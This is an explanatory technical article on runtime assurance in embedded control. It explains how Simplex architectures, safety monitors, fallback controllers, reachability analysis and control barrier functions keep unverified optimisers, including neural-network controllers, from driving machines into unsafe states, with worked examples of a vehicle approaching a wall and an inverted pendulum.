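# Separating unverified optimisers from certified safety monitors in embedded control software

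## What is separated from what, and why?

Embedded control software reads a machine's sensors and drives its motors, valves or control surfaces. Some of the best-performing programs are too complicated for anyone to prove safe, such as neural networks, planners that search through thousands of possible manoeuvres, and numerical routines that recompute the machine's course many times a second. *Runtime assurance* lets engineers use these programs by surrounding them with simpler, verified software that checks the machine while it runs and corrects or replaces commands that would lead to harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in road vehicles, walking robots, spacecraft and manipulator arms, and also in fighter aircraft, where the unverified controller is the human pilot.

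The unverified program is the *optimiser*, whether an engineer wrote it by hand or a training process produced it. Papers also call it the advanced, complex or primary controller. A *monitor* decides whether the optimiser keeps control, and a *fallback controller* takes over when the monitor rejects the optimiser. Many designs add a *guardrail*, which can alter a command before it reaches the motors.

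### One control period

An inverted pendulum is a rod hinged on top of a small cart, which has to move back and forth along a track to keep the rod from falling. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes one that researchers built to try out untested control software on a real machine. Its software runs in a loop, and each pass takes a fixed time called the *control period*. On machines like this, the control period is commonly a few hundredths of a second or less.

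Each period begins when sensors measure the cart's position and the rod's angle. The software uses these readings to update its estimate of where the cart and rod are. The optimiser and the fallback controller each use this estimate to compute a motor command. The fallback controller is a simple balancing routine that engineers know works. It computes a command in every period, even when it isn't needed, so that one is always ready.

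Next the monitor compares the estimate with two envelopes of position and angle. The outer envelope marks how far the cart and rod can go before the rod falls, and the inner one is tighter. While the pendulum is inside the inner envelope, the monitor passes the optimiser's command to the motors. Once it is outside, the monitor passes the fallback controller's command instead. The gap between the envelopes gives the fallback controller room to act. The motors move the cart, the software records which command it sent for use in the next estimate, and the loop starts again.

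Crenshaw's pendulum has no guardrail, so its monitor can only choose between two finished commands. A designer who wanted gentler intervention would put a guardrail between the optimiser and the motors. In each period, the guardrail solves a small mathematical problem to find the safe command closest to the one requested. If the optimiser requests a push of ten newtons, and any push above seven would tip the rod too far, the guardrail sends seven. Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm of this kind with a fallback controller, whose command goes to the motors when the problem has no solution.

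### One idea under several names

Hobbs and colleagues remark that engineers in different fields have reinvented this arrangement many times, so it has several names. Their umbrella term is *runtime assurance*, which covers any mechanism that sits between a controller and a machine and can change unsafe commands. The *Simplex architecture* is the version with a switch, which gives the optimiser either full control or none. *Safety filter* most often means a guardrail, which changes the command as little as possible, though Hobbs and colleagues also use the phrase for the whole family.

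The term *shield* comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A shield blocks unsafe actions both during training, when a learner controlling a physical machine could do damage, and afterwards. Engineers of self-driving vehicles often use the term *doer/checker* for an arrangement in which one component does the job and a more trustworthy one checks it. The term doesn't specify what happens after the checker finds a problem.

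The fallback controller also varies. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery controller, such as an automatic emergency brake, which handles the emergency and returns control as soon as possible, from a reversionary controller, which takes over permanently and finishes the task with less finesse. They exclude reference governors from the family because these change the controller's target and never its output.

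Separation is stricter in nuclear engineering. Canadian regulation requires a nuclear power plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, and other countries have similar rules.

### Why the optimiser stays unverified

*Verification* establishes whether a system meets its written requirements, while *validation* checks whether those requirements were the right ones for its users. *Certification* is a judgement, usually by a public authority, that a system meets the standards for its class. *Assurance* is the confidence justified by all the evidence.

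Regulators require more evidence for software whose failure would do more harm. The aviation standard DO-178B, since succeeded by DO-178C, grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha describes an aircraft with two grades of software. The autopilot is Level A. The flight guidance system that steers it is too complex for its makers to certify above Level C, but the flight control system as a whole has to reach Level A. It can do so only if no guidance command, however wrong, can push the autopilot into danger. Sha's other example is a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's behaviour, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

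The strictest safety target for civil aircraft applies to catastrophic failures. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, no such failure of a flight control system should be expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers usually translate this into a failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

Testing cannot establish such a number. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is e^(−λt). Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion per hour would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries, and strictly speaking any change to the software would restart the count.

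The safety case for the most critical software has to rest on analysis of the program and on a disciplined way of building it, and optimisers do badly here. A large neural network has no readable logic to inspect because its behaviour lies in learned parameters, often millions or billions of them. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) find that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about a program's behaviour, has severe scaling problems when applied directly to large learned models. Specification is also a problem, since nobody can write down exactly what a correct output would be for an open-ended task. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer around the learned controller, with a monitor and a verified safe controller.

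Frequent updates make matters worse, because a team that improves its optimiser every month cannot repeat a verification that takes a year. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if the safety argument rests only on the surrounding software, verification gets no harder as the optimiser grows, and the argument still holds when the optimiser is updated. They advise against this arrangement where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the complex one exhaustively, because it adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker.

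The burden moves to the *trusted part*: everything that must work for safety to hold. That means the monitor, the fallback controller, the switch between controllers and any guardrail, but also the processor and the operating system they run on. Sha sets three conditions for it. Faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt it. It must run on time. And it must keep working through every fault that the designers have undertaken to survive. In practice the separation therefore runs through every layer of the computer, as Foo's slides on Sha's work, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lay out:

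| Layer | Trusted part | Optimiser's side |
|---|---|---|
| Control method | Well-understood classical controllers that give up performance for stability | Anything useful, including methods that are hard to verify, such as neural networks |
| System software | A minimal, high-assurance operating system | Commercial real-time operating systems |
| Hardware | Simple fault-tolerant arrangements, such as triplicated processors | Standard industrial hardware |
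| Requirements | Critical functions and essential services only | Features and performance |

### From factory upgrades to Simplex

Simplex grew out of a concern about factories that could not update their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a plant's yield and demonstrated it on a pilot line. The change to the control program was small, but the technician who had written the program was gone, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process at a cost of thousands of dollars. The line manager talked the company out of trying again.

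The standard protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and follow the majority. This guards against a broken computer but not against a bug in the software, because every computer runs the same program. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

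Their solution was to let the versions differ, provided that each satisfies the same safety requirements. They compare this to baby formula, which is inferior to mother's milk but meets an infant's basic nutritional needs. In the same way, a crude controller can back up a refined one. New software first runs alongside the old on real inputs, while the system monitors its output without using it. The new software takes control only after its output has settled. To demonstrate the idea, the team invited audiences to rewrite the controller of an inverted pendulum while it was balancing, and to add any bugs they liked.

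The design, still meant for upgrades, reached control engineers in two 1998 papers by Seto, Krogh and the same two colleagues. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* applied it to a process that deposits thin films on semiconductors. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* derived the switching logic that picks a controller in each sampling period from the path the physical machine is taking.

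In *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Sha (2001) turned the upgrade technique into a general argument about reliability. The argument starts from three postulates, which Foo summarises: complexity causes bugs, the last few bugs take far more effort to remove than the first, and every budget is finite. A simple formula that fits these postulates gives the probability that a program runs for a time *t* without failing as e^(−kCt/E), where *C* is the program's logical complexity (roughly, the number of cases to check when verifying it), *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant.

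Let *kt* and *C* both be 1, and let the budget be 10 units of effort. If one team puts the whole budget into one program, its reliability is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. If three teams each write a version with a third of the budget, each version has a reliability of 0.74, and a majority vote raises that only to 0.83, which is still lower than the single program's. Now suppose the budget is split equally between one complex program and one that is ten times simpler, with a perfect test to decide when to switch from the first to the second. The system fails only if both programs fail, so its reliability is 0.996. Two equally complex programs under the same test would reach 0.97. The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently and that the test never errs, and Sha acknowledged that neither is easy to achieve.

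The flight controls of the Boeing 777 are a real-world example. The normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The backup controller is based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for decades. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can stabilise.

### The sorting example

Sha's clearest illustration is a program that sorts a list. Correct order is critical, while speed is only desirable. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, a slow method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, but cannot verify a faster, more complicated program. Can they use the faster one safely?

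In Sha's later paper, the two sorting programs run in separate virtual machines, so neither can disturb the other's memory. The fast program can access the list only through a small verified component called "permute", which lets it move items but not change, add or delete them. When the fast program finishes, permute checks in one pass that the items are in order. A timer is set based on the speed that the fast program's developers promised. If the timer expires or the check fails, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

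The result is correct whatever the fast program does. A correctly sorted list contains exactly the original items, and they are in order. The fast program cannot change which items are in the list, and the check catches any that are out of order. The timer handles the case where the program never stops. This reasoning does not depend on how the fast program works.

The protection adds little computation. For a thousand items, a good fast method needs roughly 10,000 comparisons, the check needs 999, and bubble sort can need 499,500. If the timer allows the fast program the equivalent of 20,000 comparisons, the worst case is about four per cent slower than bubble sort alone. Foo's slides have a shorter version in which bubble sort processes the fast program's output, which takes only one pass if the list is already in order. That version is safe only if the fast program stops and leaves the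 items intact, which the timer and permute are there to ensure.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides, turns the example into an exam question. Joe knows bubble sort but has only an even chance of getting the faster quicksort right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one earns a B, and an incorrect one earns an F. Joe has an even chance of an F if he submits quicksort alone, but he gets an A or a B if his program checks quicksort's result and falls back on bubble sort when the check fails.

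Control is harder than sorting. If a sort fails, bubble sort can start again from the original items, but a fallback controller has to start from wherever the optimiser left the rod, already leaning and moving. There is also no quick test of whether a motor command is correct. Sha's monitor instead rejects any command that might take the machine out of the states that the fallback controller can still stabilise. It allows all other commands, even if nobody can tell whether they are good.

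## How does a monitor know when it must take over?

To apply Sha's rule, the monitor must determine in every control period whether the fallback controller can still keep the machine safe from its current state. For anything that moves, checking only whether the machine is already breaking a safety rule detects the danger too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time.

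### The constraint set and the safe set

A machine's *state* is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as its position and speed. The *constraint set* contains every state in which the machine is not breaking any safety rule at that moment. Engineers write each rule as a formula whose value must not fall below zero. If two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, the formula is the distance between them in metres minus 30.

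The *safe set* consists of the states in the constraint set from which the machine can keep to the rules for all future time with the control available. Hobbs and colleagues show the difference between the two sets with a vehicle that drives straight at a wall at position 0. The vehicle can speed up or slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second. The only rule is that it must not go past the wall, so every state on the near side belongs to the constraint set, whatever the speed.

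From a speed of *v*, full braking takes *v* seconds and covers v²/2 metres. A vehicle at distance *d* can therefore stop in time only if v²/2 is at most *d*, which gives a speed limit:

v ≤ √(2d)

A vehicle eight metres from the wall can stop in time only if it is travelling at 4 metres per second or less. At 5 metres per second it is breaking no rule, but it needs 12.5 metres to stop.

A safe set is useful when it is *forward invariant*, meaning that a machine that starts inside the set never leaves it. This property depends on both the machine and its controller. The vehicle soon leaves the set defined by the speed limit under full thrust, but stays inside it under full braking. To see why, let h = 2d − v², which is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. If the vehicle accelerates at a rate *u*, then *h* changes at a rate of −2v(1 + u). Full braking means u = −1, so *h* stays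 constant, and a vehicle on the boundary stays on it until it stops at the wall. Any weaker braking there would push *h* below zero. Nagumo's theorem provides a general test. Under mild conditions, a set is forward invariant exactly when *h* is not decreasing at any point on its boundary.

The size of the safe set therefore depends on the fallback controller. One that brakes at half strength to spare the passengers can stop the vehicle only from speeds up to √d, or 2.83 metres per second at 8 metres. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest set that any controller could keep the machine inside the *viability kernel*. The wall's speed limit marks the boundary of this kernel, because no controller can stop the vehicle faster than full braking does. A monitor can rely only on the part of the kernel where its own fallback controller can keep the machine.

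### One unsupervised period

A monitor that only compared the speed with √(2d) would still let the vehicle crash, because nothing restrains the optimiser between checks. Suppose the control period is half a second and the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall, moving at 3.5 metres per second. The limit is 4 metres per second, so the check passes. If the optimiser then applies full thrust for the whole period, the vehicle covers 1.875 metres and reaches 4 metres per second. At the next check it is 6.125 metres from the wall, where the limit is only 3.5 metres per second. The fallback controller brakes as hard as it can, but the vehicle hits the wall at 1.9 metres per second.

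The threshold has to leave room for the worst command the optimiser could issue during one period of length *T*. After a period of full thrust, the speed is v + T and the distance is d − vT − T²/2. These values must still satisfy the original limit:

(v + T)² ≤ 2(d − vT − T²/2)

Solving for *v* gives the corrected threshold:

v ≤ √(2d + 2T²) − 2T

At 8 metres with a half-second period, the threshold is 3.06 metres per second instead of 4. After one period of full thrust, a vehicle that started at that speed is 6.34 metres from the wall and moving at 3.56, which is the limit at that distance. With the tenth-of-a-second period that Hobbs and colleagues use in their simulations, the threshold rises to 3.80, recovering most of the lost speed. If sensor readings reach the monitor one half-second period late, the optimiser runs unsupervised for a full second and the threshold drops to 2.24.

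This rule assumes the worst possible command, even though the monitor has the actual command. The algorithms of Hobbs and colleagues therefore take a *probe step*, in which the monitor uses a model of the machine to predict its state at the end of the period under the requested command, and then checks that state. At 8 metres from the wall and 3.5 metres per second, a request for full thrust fails the check. A request to coast passes, because the vehicle would end the period 6.25 metres from the wall, still at 3.5 metres per second, and the speed limit at that distance is 3.54. The corrected threshold would have made the monitor take over in both cases.

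The fallback controller never takes the machine out of the safe set, and the probe step catches any optimiser command that would. A machine that starts inside the set therefore stays there, provided the model predicts its motion correctly.

### Computing the safe set in advance

The wall has a simple formula because the vehicle's state is only two numbers. For a more complicated machine, engineers could simulate the fallback controller from a grid of starting states and record which ones it can recover from. In *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) calculate how long this would take for a machine with 11 state variables. With 100 values for each variable, the grid has 10²² points, and at a microsecond per simulation they would take 317 million years. One year of computing would allow about 17 values per variable,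 which for an angle means steps of roughly 20 degrees. The real machine would also spend nearly all its time between grid points.

A *Lyapunov function* makes the grid unnecessary. It is a formula whose value is positive everywhere except at the target state and keeps falling while the fallback controller is in charge, like the energy of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If every state with a value below some threshold satisfies the safety rules, those states form a safe set, because the machine cannot leave them under the fallback controller. For linear systems, standard optimisation software can find the largest ellipsoid of this kind. During operation, the monitor only has to evaluate the formula and compare the result with the threshold, which is a fixed number.

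A check that takes so little computation also rejects some safe states. Hobbs and colleagues consider a weight on a damped spring whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. Their Lyapunov function gives an ellipse that covers about 69 per cent of this square, and some of the states outside it are safe. The fit gets worse with more variables. Bak and colleagues report that a ball fills 79 per cent of the box around it in two dimensions, 31 per cent in four and a quarter of one per cent in ten. Their ellipsoid also excludes any state in which the fallback controller would push the motors to their limits, although the controller could recover from many of those states. Because a set computed in advance does not account for the command actually requested, designers shrink it further to allow for one period of the worst command.

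*Hamilton-Jacobi methods* can find the true boundary. They treat control as a game in which the controller always makes the best move and disturbances, such as gusts of wind, always make the worst. The value of a state is the smallest safety margin that would occur if both sides played perfectly, and the safe set contains every state whose value is zero or more. For a vehicle approaching the wall without disturbances, the value is d − v²/2, the distance left after full braking. Most machines have no such formula, so a computer has to calculate the values on a grid, and the work again grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

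### Simulating the fallback during operation

Alternatively, the monitor can check only the state that the machine is about to enter, without computing the safe set. After the probe step, the monitor simulates the fallback controller from the predicted state. It accepts the optimiser's command if the simulated machine obeys every rule throughout and ends in a *backup set*, a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely. Without a backup set, the simulation would not show whether the machine stays safe after the simulation ends. To remain in its backup set, a ground vehicle can stand still in a safe place, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit.

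For a vehicle approaching a wall, the backup set contains every state in which the vehicle is at rest or moving away from the wall. If the optimiser commands full thrust when the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall and approaching at 3.5 metres per second, the simulated vehicle hits the wall, so the monitor rejects the command. If the optimiser commands coasting from the same state, the simulated vehicle then brakes for seven periods and stops 12.5 centimetres short of the wall, so the monitor accepts the command.

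The computer has to finish this simulation in every control period. A longer manoeuvre takes more computing and gives sensor noise and model errors more time to build up. The monitor tests the rules only at sampled moments, so the simulated machine could break a rule between samples unless the designer spaces the samples closely or adds a margin. But there is no large set to recompute when the surroundings change. If someone moves the wall, the monitor needs only its new position. Designers can also combine the two methods by computing a larger backup set in advance, which shortens the simulation needed during operation.

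Hobbs and colleagues point out that with online simulation, the fallback controller need not always produce a safe manoeuvre, because the monitor tests each one before relying on it. The monitor stores the last manoeuvre that passed. If the fallback controller later fails to find another that passes, the machine carries out the stored one, which leads to the backup set. Even a neural network could propose the manoeuvres. The trusted part would then need a correct model, a correct check and a safe backup set.

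### Bounding every possible future

A simulation follows only one of the paths the real machine could take when sensors are slightly wrong, loads vary and wheels slip. *Reachability analysis* calculates a set that contains every state the machine could reach, given stated limits on these errors. Engineers have traditionally done this at design time because it takes a lot of computing. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, moved it into the control loop. Their design keeps a Lyapunov ellipsoid computed in advance but lets the machine leave it, as long as the online calculation guarantees that the fallback controller can bring it back without breaking a rule on the way.

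The calculation tracks a box of possible states. For each face of the box, it finds the fastest rate at which any nearby state could push that face outwards. It moves each face at that rate for a short time step, then repeats from the new box. Boxes are quick to compute, but the true set of reachable states is often tilted or curved, so the box around it includes states that the machine can't reach. Each step carries these errors into the next.

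Smaller steps reduce the error, as a simplified version of the wall calculation shows. Suppose the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall and its speed sensor reads 3.5 metres per second, with an error of up to 0.1. The monitor must determine whether the fallback controller can still stop the vehicle in time. With one-second steps, the calculation assumes that the vehicle spends each second at the highest speed it could have had when that second began. This gives a braking distance of 3.6 + 2.6 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 8.4 metres, which is past the wall. Half-second steps give 7.4 metres, and quarter-second steps give 6.9. The true worst case is 6.5 metres, so the one-second calculation raises a false alarm that half-second steps avoid.

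To meet its deadline, the algorithm begins with large steps, then halves them and starts again for as long as time remains. Every completed pass overestimates the danger, so stopping early can make the monitor too cautious but cannot make it miss a collision that the model allows. On an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, Bak and colleagues found that the region in which the optimiser may keep control was 227 per cent larger than with the ellipsoid alone. Their simulations suggest that a perfect method would have gained only 247 per cent. A longer journal version, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), reports tests on ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers, so the method does not need a large computer.

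Engineers of critical software need to know in advance the longest time each task can take, so a calculation that keeps improving until time runs out is awkward to use. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (2021) describes a version in which a single setting fixes both the precision and the number of steps, so the program can choose a precision that fits the time left. On an Infineon microcontroller, the smallest guaranteed bound on the running time was 32.9 milliseconds, which would fit into a control period of 50 milliseconds but not one of 20.

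In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tried the method on a one-tenth-scale self-driving race car. In each 50-millisecond period, the monitor had 25 milliseconds to bound the car's motion over the next second. It also bounded the motion of rival cars, assuming they would keep their speed and direction. Before each new pass of the calculation, it estimated whether there was time to finish. The car ran ordinary Linux instead of a real-time operating system, so it could still occasionally miss a deadline.

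Their monitor checked whether the car would hit anything if it held the optimiser's command for one second, rather than simulating the fallback controller. This is a reasonable substitute only when the car can stop within that second, and the team chose the figure by measuring how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 metres per second. At the wall, the same check would not prevent a crash. A vehicle that starts 8 metres away at 3.5 metres per second, under full thrust, is still 4 metres from the wall a second later, so the check passes, but the vehicle loses the ability to stop in time within the first half-second.

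Musau and colleagues also ran three driving programs with the switch disabled, to see how often the monitor would have raised an alarm. A program that followed the centre line had the largest share of actions that the monitor rated safe, but also the most collisions, because it performed badly when obstacles were present. A program that steered towards the widest gap often passed close to walls and other cars. The monitor flagged many of its actions, but this program crashed least. The number of alarms was therefore a poor guide to which program was dangerous. A monitor of this kind raises an alarm whenever the box of possible futures touches an obstacle, so a skilful close pass can trigger it as easily as a mistake.

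### Giving control back

After a takeover, the monitor needs a rule for when to return control to the optimiser. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback controller in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently. This is safe, but a single bad command removes the optimiser for the rest of the task. The paper's own design lets the monitor return control and also retrains the neural network during operation to make it safer.

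Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of returning control. An *unlatched* monitor gives control back as soon as the condition that triggered the takeover ends. A *latched* monitor waits for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, is latched. Once it begins to pull the aircraft up, it continues until the flight path is clear of the terrain. Some latched systems stay in fallback until a person supervises a restart of the computer.

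Unlatched switching can lead to *chatter*, in which control passes rapidly back and forth. Suppose the optimiser in the wall example requests full thrust in every period, and an unlatched monitor checks each request with a probe step. If the vehicle starts 8 metres from the wall and approaches it at 3.5 metres per second, the monitor brakes for four periods, allows thrust for one, and then brakes until the vehicle stops just short of the wall. The vehicle then moves back and forth between 12.5 and 37.5 centimetres from the wall, alternating two periods of full thrust backwards with two of full thrust forwards. It never touches the wall, so the safety rule holds, but the constant reversals would wear out the motors and be very uncomfortable for any passengers.

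The usual remedy for rapid switching is *hysteresis*, which makes the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. The monitor on Musau and colleagues' race car returned control only after the optimiser had behaved safely for 30 consecutive periods, or 1.5 seconds. Designers can also set a *dwell time*, the minimum period the fallback controller must drive before control can return. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, use one for a delivery robot whose optimiser is a learned controller. They point out that rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even when either controller alone would keep it stable. A long dwell time prevents this, but it may keep the robot from using its better controller for longer than necessary.

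### Choosing among several fallbacks

A single fallback controller has to suit every situation, which limits what the optimiser can do before the monitor takes over. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give the monitor several to choose from. Their delivery robot drives along pavements and must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. It has two fallback controllers, which both steer towards a point further along the path. One is designed for a speed of 1 metre per second and can recover from a wider range of states, while the other is designed for 1.5 metres per second and usually recovers sooner.

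Most of the computing happens in advance. For each fallback controller, a program divides the possible states into small cells, where a state is the robot's distance from the path and the direction it is facing. Reachability analysis then bounds every course the robot could take from each cell. A cell counts as safe if the robot always stays within 1 metre of the path and settles close to it within 3.5 seconds. The program repeats this for different path curvatures, because a controller that can recover on a straight may fail on a bend. The analysis took about 100 minutes per fallback controller on a laptop. During operation, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the cells that are safe for every curvature in that estimate. This lets it account for the current situation without running a reachability analysis in each period.

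The monitor follows three switching rules:

- **While the optimiser drives**, the monitor predicts where its command will take the robot and looks for a fallback controller that could recover from there, trying the quickest first. If it finds one, it allows the command and remembers that controller. If it finds none, the last one it remembered takes over.
- **During a recovery**, the monitor can change to a quicker fallback controller once the robot is in a state that the quicker one can handle. It never changes back to a slower one, so the switching has to end.
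- **To return control**, the monitor waits until the robot is inside a small ellipsoid around the path, where theory guarantees stability however often control changes hands. This replaces the fixed dwell time of the 2025 design.

To test these rules, the team injected faults that sent the robot off course. In the first simulations, the fault reversed the optimiser's steering for three seconds, and the simulated robot followed exactly the equations used in the advance calculations. The monitor predicted one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead. In 1,000 runs of each version, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both fallback controllers available, the robot drifted 0.44 metres on average before the monitor took over from the optimiser, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when only one was available.

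The guarantee failed as soon as the robot's motion became more realistic. In a physics simulator with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, looking one period ahead let the robot stray as far as 3.3 metres. The team then injected faults into the real robot as it drove around circles of three different sizes. The largest distances from the path, in metres, were:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | 1 m/s fallback only | 1.5 m/s fallback only | Both |
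|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Looking further ahead has the same effect as a larger *T* in the wall formula. The monitor assumes that the optimiser will act unsupervised for longer, so it takes over sooner. This compensates for effects missing from the equations, such as wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond. The team found by experiment that a margin of 15 periods was sufficient, but their proofs do not show that it will be enough on another surface or with a heavier load. They suggest adding the missing effects to the advance calculations, so that the margin could be derived by proof.

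The results for 10 periods also count against the new design. Each fallback controller kept the robot within the limit when used alone, but the combination exceeded the limit three times in 43 takeovers. This happened when the monitor switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery. Having a choice of controllers had helped slightly in the ideal simulation, but it made the real robot less safe at this setting.

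In a final test, the optimiser was a neural network trained on recordings of a person driving the robot. It drove an urban route three times, with the monitor looking 12 periods ahead. The monitor intervened about once per run and for little more than a second at most, not counting takeovers at the start and end of the route, which the team attributes to breaks in the planned path. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. The test shows that the arrangement can work on a real street, but three runs are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

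The monitor used little of the 50-millisecond control period. Over 81,749 decisions on the circular tracks, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average, a gap Jäger and colleagues have not yet explained. Their worst case is only the slowest decision they measured on an Intel Core i7 processor, whereas the 32.9 milliseconds on the Infineon microcontroller is a guaranteed upper limit on the calculation time.

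## Can the safety layer do less than cut the optimiser off?

Switching to the fallback controller interrupts the task and can jolt the machine. Several designs intervene less, and the simplest don't use the machine's state.

### Fixed limits on commands

A *clamp* replaces any command outside a permitted range with the nearest one inside it. If the motors accept commands between −1 and 1, a request for 3 becomes 1. Hobbs and colleagues also describe smooth clamps, such as tanh(u), whose output approaches the limit gradually. A *rate limit* restricts how much the command may change from one period to the next, which protects gearboxes and structures from sudden reversals. Both take a line or two of code, so engineers can verify them completely.

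Neither a clamp nor a rate limit takes account of where the machine is. When the vehicle in the wall example is 8 metres away and approaching at 3.5 metres per second, a full-thrust command of 1 is within the permitted range, but after half a second of it the vehicle can no longer stop in time. The same command is harmless 100 metres from the wall. A tighter clamp doesn't solve the problem, because even a ban on forward thrust would let the vehicle coast into the wall. A rate limit restricts only changes in the command, so it lets a steady request for full thrust through.

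A rate limit in the wrong place can cause a crash. Suppose the limit lets the command change by at most 0.5 per half-second period, and also applies to the fallback controller. The fallback controller takes over from full thrust, with the vehicle 8 metres from the wall and moving at 3.5 metres per second, and commands full braking. The motors receive 0.5, then 0, then −0.5. By the time full braking begins, the vehicle is 2.5 metres from the wall and still moving at 3.5 metres per second, and it needs more than 6 metres to stop. The rate limit therefore belongs on the optimiser's side of the switch. If the motors themselves respond this slowly, the safe set has to be calculated with the delay included.

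### The closest safe command

A guardrail looks for the command closest to the one requested that keeps the machine in the safe set. Take the vehicle at 8 metres and 3.5 metres per second again, with a control period of half a second. If the motors apply a command *u* throughout the period, the vehicle ends it moving at 3.5 + 0.5u, at a distance of 6.25 − 0.125u. The square of the speed must not exceed twice the distance:

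(3.5 + 0.5u)² ≤ 2(6.25 − 0.125u)

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

u² + 15u − 1 ≤ 0

The largest command that satisfies this is (−15 + √229)/2, or about 0.07. The optimiser requested 1, so the guardrail reduces the thrust to 0.07, whereas a switch would have commanded −1.

The guardrail trims the command as little as possible in the first period. This leaves the vehicle on the edge of the safe set, where only full braking is safe. If the optimiser keeps commanding full thrust, the small first change has only postponed the hard braking, and the guardrail has to brake at full strength for the next seven periods.

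### Control barrier functions

To brake more gently, a guardrail has to start earlier. Most guardrails do this with a *control barrier function*, a formula *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Nagumo's theorem asks only that *h* is not decreasing on the boundary itself. The boundary has no thickness, so a guardrail that acted only there would have no room to work in. The control barrier condition applies throughout the safe set and limits how fast *h* may fall:

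ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here *x* is the state, *u* is the command, and ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes under that command. The designer chooses α, which can be any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set, *h* is large and the condition permits almost any command. On the boundary, α is zero and the condition becomes Nagumo's. In between, *h* can shrink no faster than e^(−γt), so it never reaches zero.

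In many machines the command enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes the condition a linear inequality in *u*. The guardrail then has to solve a *quadratic program*, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities:

minimise ‖u − u_requested‖²
subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0, with u within the motors' limits

Standard software solves such programs quickly and finds a solution whenever one exists. Each safety rule adds an inequality, so one program can enforce several rules at once. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of guardrail an *active set invariance filter*.

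For the vehicle, h = 2d − v², which changes at a rate of −2v(1 + u). With α(h) = γh, the condition becomes

u ≤ −1 + γh/(2v)

At 8 metres and 3.5 metres per second, *h* is 3.75. If γ is 1, the largest permitted command is −0.46, so the guardrail brakes at a little under half strength, although coasting would still have been safe. The table shows what each design sends to the motors while the optimiser keeps requesting full thrust:

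| Design | 1st period | 2nd period | 3rd period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the fallback controller | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Closest command with a safe next state | 0.07 | −1 | −1 |
| Barrier condition with γ = 1 | −0.46 | −0.70 | −0.83 |

A larger γ makes the vehicle brake later and harder. With γ = 2, the first command is 0.071, slightly above the exact limit of 0.066. The barrier condition guarantees safety only if the guardrail applies it continuously, but a real guardrail holds each command for a whole period. Holding 0.071 for half a second takes the vehicle just outside the safe set, so the designer has to add a margin or also check the state at the end of the period.

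Hobbs and colleagues compared switches and guardrails in a simulation of this vehicle, using a control period of 0.1 seconds and an optimiser that always requested full thrust. Because of α, the guardrails intervened more gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further inside the safe set.

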